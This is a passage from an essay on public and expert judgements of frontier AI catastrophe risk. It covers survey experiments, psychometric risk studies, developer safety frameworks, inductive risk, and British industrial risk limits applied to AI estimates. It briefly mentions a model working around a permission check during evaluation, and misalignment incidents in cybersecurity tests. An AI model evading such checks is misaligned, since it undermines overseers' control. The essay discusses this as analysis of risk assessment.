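| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out half of the roughly 180 people present. There was no control group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard. The result is still informative about newcomers, because an hour of argument and questions left most of them more alarmed. This gives some reason to doubt that explanation will calm people about AI.

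The largest of the three projects gave much weaker material to a much broader public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. The experiments mainly tested the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Participants read five short news items about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

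The items about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in both experiments that used that scale. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent fall in concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause *or be capable of causing* each harm, so it combined likelihood and capability, which a risk assessor would keep separate. Hoes and Gilardi, like Kestin and Soares, do not report whether the effect lasted.

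The third project tested persuasion more than explanation. The Seismic Foundation wants the public to press for rules on AI, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, describe its search for messages that would help. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

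Trippenbach and colleagues had people choose between messages on six themes and concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. The ranking does not establish this, because one theme had to come last, and a message can lose to one about jobs and still be convincing. The researchers also did not measure what people believed before and after, or whether anyone later signed a petition. The ranking is compatible with the Harvard result, since people who come to hear about extinction for an hour differ from people who compare single sentences about it on a screen.

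Seismic's researchers hope that concern about jobs and children will create political demand for measures that also reduce catastrophic risk. This approach may succeed politically, but a voter who supports a safety law out of fear for their job has not accepted, or even considered, an expert's assessment of catastrophe.

### Understanding and permission

British institutions have moved away from the deficit model since 1985. A House of Lords committee criticised it in 2000 for treating the public as passive recipients of expert knowledge, and the Royal Society's 2026 follow-up to the Bodmer report describes a shift towards two-way dialogue. Many people still want more information. In a 2025 British survey cited in the follow-up, three-fifths said they heard too little about science. A clear explanation would also help people judge Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment, which they cannot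 do properly unless they know that it leaves out misuse by people.

The experiments suggest that information can change people's beliefs about the probability of an AI catastrophe, at least for a while. But even if everyone accepted the median expert's estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 under rapid progress, they could still object to anyone taking that risk. Similarly, a surgeon still needs a patient's consent to operate when the patient understands the odds as well as the surgeon does.

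The analogy is limited because nobody can ask eight billion people for individual consent, and governments often impose risks on citizens who object, as when they license a chemical plant. Someone who thinks elected governments should make these decisions can therefore accept all the evidence above and still value public explanation because it helps voters keep a check on those governments.

The Cumbrian farmers lived under roughly that arrangement. The ministry imposed its ban under an Act of Parliament, and the farmers complied although many doubted the science. The food controls worked without everyone having to agree about caesium, which is a real advantage of lawful authority. But the arrangement also made the farmers' opinions hard to see. They kept their suspicions of Sellafield out of media interviews, partly because relatives and neighbours worked there. "We can't argue with them,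 but you can think your own ideas," one told Wynne's team. By Wynne's account, the hostility of 1986 had been building for years, but it would have surprised officials who took the earlier quiet for acceptance.

A company that releases a frontier model usually has no comparable law to point to, so if the public stops believing its estimate, the company can't rely on a legal mandate as the ministry can.

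## How people judge whether a risk is acceptable

A person can understand a risk estimate, believe it and still refuse the risk. For more than fifty years, researchers have studied what else people weigh in that decision. Most of their evidence concerns older hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides, so applying it to frontier AI takes some guesswork.

### What behaviour reveals

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Starr used accident statistics to study how much risk people find acceptable. He assumed that society arrives by trial and error at an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If so, the risks people already run show how much risk they will accept. He estimated the risk of death from activities such as hunting, flying and using electricity, put a dollar value on the benefits, and plotted one against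 the other.

Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary ones that bring the same benefit. He also thought that acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, refitted Starr's data and got quite different curves. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit. For involuntary ones it rose with about the sixth power, which would mean accepting about 64 times the risk for twice the benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. The refitted curves also cross, so they give no constant ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk, and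 Otway and Cohen considered any such figure speculative. The benefit estimates were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while another reasonable method gave about $100. Starr stated caveats, but people who cited his results often left them out.

The other problem, which better statistics would not have solved, is that people can run a risk without consenting to it. In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) contrasts a worker who lives beside a plant for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant opened. Both run the same risk, but only the worker chose it. Using AI is also weak evidence of consent, since most heavy users in the Annenberg survey thought the government had done too little to regulate it. People who have never used a frontier model have made no choice that could imply consent,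 although a catastrophe would affect them too.

### Asking people instead

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues responded to Starr by asking people directly about risks. Their method became the psychometric paradigm, which uses rating scales to find which features of a hazard make people see it as risky. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein report in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that such studies support Starr's claim that people tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. But voluntariness was only one of several influences, along with familiarity, control, catastrophic potential and fairness.

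The 1978 participants, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study in 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. Some participants ranked the 30 items by risk of death, gave the least risky a 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 200 meant twenty times as risky. The rest did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be.

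Finally, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon death follows, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, whether personal skill can prevent harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

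The researchers averaged the answers for each hazard and looked for scales that rise and fall together. Hazards that people consider voluntary, for instance, also tend to seem controllable. Factor analysis uses such correlations to replace many scales with a few underlying factors. With two factors, the model is roughly:

average rating of a hazard on a scale = (weight of dread in that scale × the hazard's dread score) + (weight of the unknown in that scale × the hazard's unknown score) + error

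Two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, accounted for 84% of the variation in people's average ratings of different risks in 2013, compared with 80% in 1978. Dread risk combines catastrophic potential, gut-level fear and lack of control, while unknown risk combines newness, delayed effects and poor understanding.

Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of almost every scale in the early studies. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared how four groups ranked it among the 30 hazards, with 1 as the riskiest:

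| Group | People | Rank of nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 |
| College students | 30 | 1 |
| Active Club (business and professional people) | 25 | 8 |
| Risk experts | 15 | 20 |

The experts seem to have treated "risk" as another word for expected deaths. Their ratings followed the best estimates of annual deaths very closely and had no relation to any of the nine features. Laypeople's ratings followed annual deaths only moderately, even though laypeople can estimate annual deaths reasonably well when asked, so they evidently meant something broader by "risk".

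Much of the difference between lay and expert judgments of nuclear power came from the possibility of disaster. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were a disastrous one, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, excluding later cancers. The lay groups therefore disagreed with the experts on the factual question of how bad an accident could be, and probably also on how much weight a rare disaster deserves, but a ranking of risks cannot separate these two disagreements.

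People ranked hazards in much the same order in 2013 as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between average perceived risks. But the correlation between seeing a risk as high and wanting it lower fell from 0.66 in 1978, among people who had judged risks first, to 0.19 in 2013, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants in 2013 rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items, yet on average wanted almost no reduction in that risk. They rated motor vehicles considerably less risky but wanted them about five to eight times safer. An average can hide disagreement, since the answers of someone who wants a tenfold reduction and someone who would accept a tenfold increase cancel out. Still, a high perceived risk is evidently a poor guide to what people will accept.

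### Frontier AI, feature by feature

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including artificial intelligence, on the same nine scales. But people who rate "artificial intelligence" may be thinking of a chatbot or a hiring program. Researchers must largely infer from other hazards how people would rate a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

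Even people who choose not to use a chatbot face the risk that a stranger will use a model to build a weapon, so a frontier AI catastrophe would count as involuntary for almost everyone. How much voluntariness matters is less clear than Starr thought. In 1978 it had almost no correlation with perceived risk (0.08). In 2013, when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other features constant, each step towards "involuntary" went with 10 more points of perceived risk, on a scale where the average hazard scored about 30.

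That analysis is fragile because it had to separate the effects of nine closely related features using only 30 hazards. Oddly, it also found that, with everything else constant, people saw hazards as riskier when they were more controllable. Lack of control is still a large part of the dread factor. On the control scale, people rate whether their own skill or diligence can prevent death. A careful driver has some protection of this kind, but a careful user of AI has none against an engineered virus. The AP-NORC poll measured whether people want the government to keep AI under human control, which is a different question.

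Frontier AI resembles nuclear power most in its catastrophic potential. Slovic and colleagues found that dread, which includes this feature, best predicted how strictly people wanted a hazard regulated. Americans may well fear mass death from AI, but nobody has shown that this fear drives the demand for rules, and many people want guardrails for other reasons.

People may use an AI model every day without ever having heard of covert capabilities, so AI can be both familiar and new to them. Nuclear power seemed highly unknown in 1978 but ranked only tenth of 30 on that factor in 2013, so a technology can come to seem less strange over time. If the same happens with AI, people may worry less about it even if the models have become more dangerous.

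Accidents can also alarm people without killing anyone, if they suggest that nobody fully understands the technology. Slovic and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979, which caused no immediate deaths but did great damage to the American nuclear industry. Specialists react similarly. For example, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating after the incidents in cybersecurity tests.

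Later studies also measured fairness, which the original nine scales had left out, and an unequal split of risks and benefits formed part of the dread factor. Fischhoff makes fairness central to his proposal, under which a technology is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a technology passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Frontier AI might pass this test and fail Fischhoff's, because a farmer with no access to the models would suffer in a catastrophe but receive none of the profits. Fischhoff concedes that nobody can question everyone about every technology, so in practice a regulator would have to estimate what people would accept.

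Personal benefit also seems to affect how people see the risks of radiation. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reports that the public rates nuclear power and waste as high risks but medical X-rays as a much lower one, while most radiation experts see less risk in nuclear power and more in X-rays than the public does. Slovic attributes the gap partly to the direct benefit patients get and partly to trust in the people who manage the technology. By analogy, someone whose illness AI helped to treat might accept more risk from it than someone who had only lost work to it.

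Harm to future people is the hardest feature to apply to frontier AI. Laypeople's judgements of risk are sensitive to threats to future generations, and hazards that seem to pose such threats also tend to seem catastrophic. But the usual example is radioactive waste, which harms people who will exist. Human extinction would prevent future people from existing at all, and ratings of waste cannot measure how much people care about that.

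### Risk and benefit in 71 AI scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, applied the psychometric approach to AI itself. They surveyed 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110) and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, ranging from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was good or bad overall. The averages, on a scale from −100 to +100, were:

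| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Overall value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public rated these developments as less likely than the experts did, but as riskier and less useful. This is compatible with the American forecasts, in which the public gave disaster a lower probability, because a rating of "risk" is not a probability. However, the public thought some dramatic outcomes were more likely than the experts did, including AI destroying humanity and humans losing control of AI.

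Brauner and colleagues then estimated how each group combines risk and benefit into an overall judgement. With ratings expressed from −1 to +1, the equations are approximately:

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

Benefit counts about twice as much as risk for the public and about three times as much for the experts. The lower relative weight that experts give to risk explains little of the disagreement, because their equation also starts from a lower baseline, which offsets most of the difference in weights. Putting the public's average ratings into the experts' equation gives about −20, almost exactly the public's own verdict. The groups reach different verdicts mainly because they see different risks and benefits.

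This may not hold for catastrophic risks. The averages include both job creation and human extinction, and people may weigh risk against benefit differently when the risk is mass death.

### Liking and judging

In the German survey, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Nothing about the technology requires this, because a technology can be both useful and dangerous. For example, an AI model able to cure diseases might also be able to design new ones.

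Slovic and other psychologists explain the pattern by the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge something's risks and benefits from their general feeling about it instead of assessing each separately. Someone who likes a technology will rate its benefits high and its risks low, and someone who dislikes it will do the reverse. In experiments published in 2000, Finucane, Slovic and colleagues told people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits. Many then rated its risk lower, although they had learned nothing new about the risk. The inverse link between risk and benefit ratings also became stronger when people had to answer quickly, as one would expect if they were relying on feeling.

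Slovic and colleagues describe a study that grouped people by how they saw a set of hazards. One group saw beneficial activities as safe, consistent with the affect heuristic, but another saw some activities as both risky and highly beneficial. Even when survey respondents rate beneficial activities as safer, feeling may not be the reason. A person who trusts developers, for example, may reasonably expect both larger benefits and fewer accidents.

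If the heuristic does influence judgements of frontier AI, it can mislead in either direction. A pleasant and useful assistant could make people underestimate the danger of the underlying model, and anger about lost jobs could make them overestimate the danger of an AI-enabled pandemic. Experts are susceptible too. The German experts showed the same pattern in weaker form, and a developer's staff presumably like their product more than most people do.

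### How much the ratings explain

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that the paradigm's impressive results come from averaging people's answers. In the study by Hussain and colleagues, the nine scales explained 82% of the variation in average perceived risk across 1,004 hazards. When Sjöberg analysed individual answers, the usual factors explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation.

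An invented example shows how a model can explain most of the variation in average risk ratings but much less of the variation in individual ratings. Suppose each person's rating of a hazard has a part that everyone shares, with a variance of 1, and a personal part, with a variance of 3. A model that captures the shared part perfectly explains 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, of the variation in individual ratings. If a researcher averages the ratings of 75 people, the personal parts largely cancel and their variance falls to 3/75, or 0.04. The same model then explains 1/1.04, or 96%, of the variation in the averages. Averages can therefore show why nuclear power worries people more than bicycles do, but they reveal little about the individual differences that disputes about legitimacy usually involve, such as why one neighbour accepts a reactor and another does not.

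The two factors are also less clear-cut than they seemed. Across the 1,004 risks, Hussain and colleagues found one dominant factor resembling dread, and a second that explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge, which were expected to belong to the second factor, were related at least as strongly to the first. The researchers could also explain 75% of the variation in perceived risk using only the words that people associate with each hazard's name. Adding these associations to the nine scales raised the explained share to 91%, so the scales miss something, perhaps part of the emotional response. Sjöberg had suggested that they also miss the sense that a technology interferes with nature.

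In a 2001 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The 15 experts in the 1979 study included a geographer, an economist and a lawyer, and few of the 15 could have been specialists in most of the 30 hazards. Later studies often compared groups that differed in age, sex or education as well as expertise. The German survey has the same weakness, because 78% of its experts were men, compared with 48% of its public, and men tend to rate technological risks lower. The evidence that experts only count deaths while the public also weighs other concerns is therefore weak, though the claim remains plausible for some hazards.

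### Errors to correct or values to respect

People would disagree about what governments should do with the psychology of risk even if it were settled. Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that public alarm leads regulators to spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. One of his cases was a dispute over $9.3 million of extra cleaning at a waste site. The site was a swamp where no children played, and it was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised that to 245 days. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, with some insulation from politics, to set priorities across agencies.

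The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives psychological reasons for a similar view. He argues that when people can easily picture a terrible outcome, they tend to react to the outcome and neglect its probability. He favours cost-benefit analysis by expert agencies as a check on such reactions. He accepts that people may care about things other than the number of deaths, such as who dies. But he suspects that many answers in psychometric studies are quick intuitions that people would revise if they knew the facts. He also thinks that people often call a risk "involuntary" just because it is hard or expensive to avoid.

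Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues replied in 2006 that Sunstein treats too many public fears as errors. Drawing on Kahan's work on cultural cognition, they argued that people's fears express their views of how society should be organised. If so, an insulated panel that corrects these fears also overrides the values behind them. Sunstein answered that people with very different values often agree about a risk once the facts are clear, and that a democracy owes respect to its citizens' values but not to their factual mistakes. Harry Otway, who had criticised Starr's curves, argued more cynically with Kerry Thomas in 1982 that disputes about risk are often really about whether the institutions in charge are legitimate and who bears the hazards.

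A simplified, hypothetical release decision shows the strengths of each side. Suppose the model in the earlier example, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people, carries that risk every year but also saves 12,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. The risk amounts to 10,000 expected deaths a year, so counting lives favours release by 2,000 a year. Suppose also that most of the public opposes release.

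If people oppose the release because a film gave them a vivid image of the catastrophe and they ignore the odds, Breyer and Sunstein have a good case for overruling them. The same reasoning applies to a complacent public. The American public thinks a smaller AI disaster is less likely than experts do, so a panel that corrected the public's estimate might well regulate more strictly. But the panel would need reliable numbers. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 800, the expected death toll would be 12,500, more than the number of lives the release would save, and no test of a frontier model can distinguish one in 800 from one in 1,000. Sunstein himself supports extra precaution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, which would count against release here.

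Suppose the opponents accept all the numbers but object that the company never asked the people it would put at risk, many of whom would get none of the medical benefit. Kahan and Slovic are right that this objection is not a mistake, and a more accurate death toll would not answer it. Their approach is weaker when the opposition rests on a false belief, such as that the model has already killed people. Deferring to that belief would lead to 2,000 avoidable deaths a year without serving anyone's values. Respecting citizens' values also does not settle whether to release the model when those values conflict, as they would if patients waiting for treatment wanted it released.

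A government could distinguish the two kinds of opposition, at least roughly, by correcting the false belief and seeing who still objects. It would then owe the remaining opponents a reason why the company or the government may impose the risk on them.

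## The value judgements inside a risk assessment

In the hypothetical release decision, everyone could take the one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths as given and argue only about what to do. To produce such a number, real assessors must first choose which harms to count, what period and baseline to use, how to add up different harms, and how much evidence to require before reporting a danger. Two competent teams can make these choices differently without either making a mistake.

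### Which harms count

Late in 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments added no new safeguards. With cost-effective safeguards, it was above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

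One expert could consistently give both these numbers and the median LEAP expert's 1% by 2030 under rapid progress, because the two studies define catastrophe differently. In LEAP, a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity, while in the Delphi study it could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a vast intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the severity scale, told experts to use the highest severity level if several types of harm were possible. A cyberattack that caused more than $100 billion in damage would therefore count as catastrophic even if it killed nobody.

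The definition easily gets lost when others report the result. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. Yet an expert who expected the bloodless cyberattack would have raised the average as much as one who expected an engineered pandemic.

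AI developers draw the line in other places again. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the documents in which twelve developers say how they will manage catastrophic risk. Only a few of the twelve put numbers on the harm they want to prevent. Set beside the surveys, two of these definitions look like this:

| Definition | Deaths | Or damage |
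|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, smaller event | at least 50 | at least $100 billion |
| xAI, misuse | more than 100 | more than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, severe harm | thousands dead or gravely injured | hundreds of billions of dollars |
| MIT, catastrophic harm | more than 1 million | more than $100 billion, or intangible harm |
| Forecasting Research Institute, larger catastrophe | more than a tenth of humanity | not included |

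A definition that covers both deaths and money also implies an exchange rate between them. The Delphi study pairs $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. The LEAP question about the smaller event pairs the same sum with 50 deaths, or $2 billion per death. By comparison, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in since-withdrawn guidance for its inspectors of chemical sites (*Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*), valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. The survey designers probably did not intend any exchange rate, but anyone who uses their category to set priorities will treat the paired losses as equally serious.

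Risk assessments leave out some harms. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that developers concentrate on sudden disasters such as a biological attack and neglect harms that build up slowly, including mass discrimination, economic loss and the erosion of democratic norms. One argument for the narrower list is that a society can notice slow harm and change course, but may not get the chance to do so after an engineered pandemic. OpenAI and Meta give criteria for including a risk, such as being measurable and either instantaneous or irremediable. Stelling and colleagues complain that neither company explains why the excluded risks fail these criteria.

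Cohere, a Canadian developer, leaves out the risk of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, on the grounds that the research is still immature. Other developers include that risk despite the immature research. Cohere evidently wants good evidence of a danger before planning for it, while the others plan for a danger they cannot yet rule out.

### Period, territory and baseline

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several further choices that anyone who limits a risk has to make. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, while nuclear regulators set them per reactor-year. For AI, a period of twelve months would suit the business calendar, but a terrorist group might need several years to develop a weapon with a model's help, and any resulting deaths would fall outside the assessment. Whoever sets the limit must also decide which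 area to cover. The American nuclear regulator considers the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. A frontier model has no comparable surrounding area, because people can use it or suffer from its misuse anywhere.

The choice of baseline is more contentious. Terrorists and hackers existed before AI, so assessors often report marginal risk, the amount by which a model raises a danger above some existing level. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer this measure for dangers that AI worsens but does not create. It would make little sense to blame a new model for every cyberattack, or to withhold it because of information already available in libraries.

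Developers do not agree on what to compare a model with. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) documents comparisons with human performance, earlier states of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If the baseline moves up with each release, the total risk can grow without any single release looking dangerous. Suppose that regulators allow any model that raises the risk of a biological attack by no more than 10% over the models already available. Ten releases in a row that each raised the risk by 10% would all pass, and the risk would end up about 2.6 times as high as at the start (1.1¹⁰).

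Competition makes this worse. Stelling and colleagues point to clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks that let each company consider its rivals' safeguards. In the version they examined, Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk, so it might lower its requirements. If each company reasons this way about the others, all of them can relax their safeguards, and each can defend its decision as realistic and correctly report a small marginal risk, although people exposed to the danger would care about the total risk.

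### How much evidence is enough

Inductive risk is the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In 1953, the American philosopher Richard Rudner used this idea to argue that scientists make value judgements as scientists, and not only as citizens. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job. Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

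A simple model of a threshold decision makes the point precise. Suppose that after testing a model, an evaluator puts the probability that it has crossed a capability threshold at *p*. Declaring the threshold crossed when it has not been is a false alarm, with cost *F*. Declaring it uncrossed when the model has in fact crossed it is a miss, with cost *M*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from declaring it crossed, and *p* × *M* from declaring it uncrossed. The evaluator should therefore declare it crossed whenever

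*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a dangerous model is as bad as raising a false alarm, an evaluator should call a model dangerous only when the probability that it is dangerous is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, any probability above 1% is enough. Two evaluators who agree that the probability is 10% can therefore report opposite findings, and no further test of the model would show which of them has weighed the two errors correctly.

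Anthropic faced this kind of decision about automated research. METR's central estimate fell just short of the threshold, but its range extended well beyond it. A company that feared missing a real crossing much more than raising a false alarm could have treated the threshold as crossed on the same evidence.

The philosopher Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by showing that scientists also make such judgements earlier, while producing their data. One of her examples was research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined slides of rat liver for tumours, and others who re-examined the same slides counted different numbers. A pathologist who counts borderline cases as tumours is less likely to miss a carcinogen but more likely to label a harmless chemical as one. Someone who reviews an AI model's transcripts faces similar borderline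 cases, such as a model that works around a permission check to finish a task. The reviewer can record this as an attempt to evade control or as a clumsy attempt to help, and the published rate depends on thousands of these decisions.

Douglas argues that scientists can legitimately demand more evidence when an error would do harm, but should never believe a result because they want it to be true. On this view, a developer can ask for unusually strong proof that a model is safe because a mistake could kill millions, but it cannot count the revenue from a release as evidence of safety.

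### Can assessors just report probabilities?

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do about it. Jeffrey also thought that Rudner's proposal could not work, because people use one finding for many purposes and no single standard of evidence suits them all. The evidence that a vaccine is safe might be strong enough for giving it to animals but not to children. An evaluator who followed Jeffrey's advice would report the 10% and let a regulator or a legislature weigh the consequences of error.

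Rudner had anticipated this argument. To report that a probability is 10%, he argued, a scientist must accept that 10% is the right figure, which is also a judgement on incomplete evidence. Douglas's objection is more practical. Scientists must classify the borderline slides before they can calculate any probability, and they cannot attach a separate probability to every small choice in a long study. Defenders of Jeffrey's division of labour have a reasonable answer to both objections. Scientists can report a range instead of a single figure, and can recalculate the result with the borderline cases counted the other way to see whether the value judgement mattered.

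Jeffrey's reply seems largely right about the biggest value judgement, which is how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Assessors can leave that judgement to someone else, and reporting a range, as METR did, does this better than announcing that a threshold has not been crossed. The reply works less well for choices within the research, such as which tests to run and how to grade them. If different reasonable choices would give anything from 1% to 30%, a decision-maker who receives only "10%" has in effect accepted the assessor's choices without seeing them.

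The division of labour also requires someone to take the probability and make the decision. Anthropic does both of the jobs that Jeffrey separates, because it assesses the risk and decides what to do about it. Better estimates do not remove the need to judge which risks are acceptable. *Better science does not make decisions easier* (Ale, 2014) reviews forty years of progress in estimating risks and finds that the basic questions about acceptability remain.

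### From 50 deaths to 820 million

Regulators of older industries have often used a number to state how much risk is too much. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable in practice whatever their benefits, apart from exceptional cases. Those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In between, operators may run a risk for the sake of its benefits if they reduce it as far as reasonably practicable. For a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical works beside a housing estate, HSE proposed to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

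HSE derived this limit from a political decision. Canvey Island, on the Thames, had a cluster of hazardous industrial sites near homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk remaining after improvements was only just tolerable. HSE then used that level of risk as a guide for other sites.

HSE's criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warned that it may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It was never meant for catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity. Extending it to AI is only an exercise, but it shows how much one value judgement can matter.

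To extend the limit to larger accidents, one has to decide how fast the permitted frequency should fall as the number of deaths rises. A general formula is

limit for *N* deaths = (1 / 5,000) × (50 / *N*)^*a*

With *a* = 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, so the expected toll at the limit is one death per century for every size of accident. HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumed this slope. With *a* = 2, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. *Flood risk evaluation*, a textbook chapter, calls the first rule risk neutral and the second risk averse, and reports that the Netherlands uses the second for industrial installations because of public aversion to large numbers of deaths.

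A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, or 16.4 million times as many as 50. The median LEAP expert's estimates, spread evenly over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, come to about 0.22% a year under rapid progress (1% in total) and about 0.018% a year under slow progress (0.08% in total).

| | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Limit for 50 deaths | 1 in 5,000 |
| Limit for 820 million deaths, inverse proportion | about 1 in 80 billion |
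| Limit for 820 million deaths, inverse square | about 1 in 1.3 billion billion |
| Median expert, rapid progress | about 1 in 450 |
| Median expert, slow progress | about 1 in 5,600 |

Changing *a* from 1 to 2 makes the limit about 16 million times stricter. Neither value is scientifically wrong. Someone who chooses 1 cares about the expected number of deaths, while someone who chooses 2 thinks that losing many people at once is worse than losing the same number in separate accidents. The guidance for chemical sites noted that research had questioned including this extra aversion, so specialists disagree about it even for ordinary industry.

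The experts' estimate is intolerable under either limit, however. Under rapid progress, it is about 180 million times the gentler limit. It is also 11 times the limit for an accident that kills 50, so it would be intolerable under any rule that is at least as strict about 820 million deaths as about 50. A critic could fairly conclude that philosophers make too much of value judgements, since people with very different values would reach the same verdict here. The slope would matter if developers reduced the risk to, for example, one in a trillion a year. That would satisfy the gentler limit but still be more than a million times too high for the stricter one, although no known method could confirm an estimate that low.

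Choosing a different limit does change the verdict. HSE also has a limit for individuals, under which a member of the public should not face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity imposed in the wider interest of society. If a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, the average person's risk is a tenth of the chance of the catastrophe. Under rapid progress this is about 1 in 4,500 a year, roughly twice the limit. Under slow progress it is about 1 in 56,000, which falls within HSE's tolerable region. The same slow-progress estimate is about 15 million times too high under the inverse-proportion limit on mass deaths. The individual limit gives each person the same protection however many people share the danger. HSE says concern about wider harm to society often affects its decisions far more than the individual limits do.

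The comparison has other weaknesses. The experts' 1% assumes rapid progress, so a full estimate would have to weight each scenario by its probability. The figure is also a median opinion, not a measured frequency. It covers AI from every developer, whereas the British limit applies to a single industrial activity. To keep the total risk within a given limit, the limit for each developer would have to be lower still.

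The calculation also leaves out benefits. HSE observes that electricity kills people every year but saves many more, and someone who expects AI to prevent pandemics could say the same about AI. This is a serious argument for treating AI differently from a chemical works, but it requires somebody to decide how many lives saved would justify a chance of losing 820 million.

### Who sets the tolerance now

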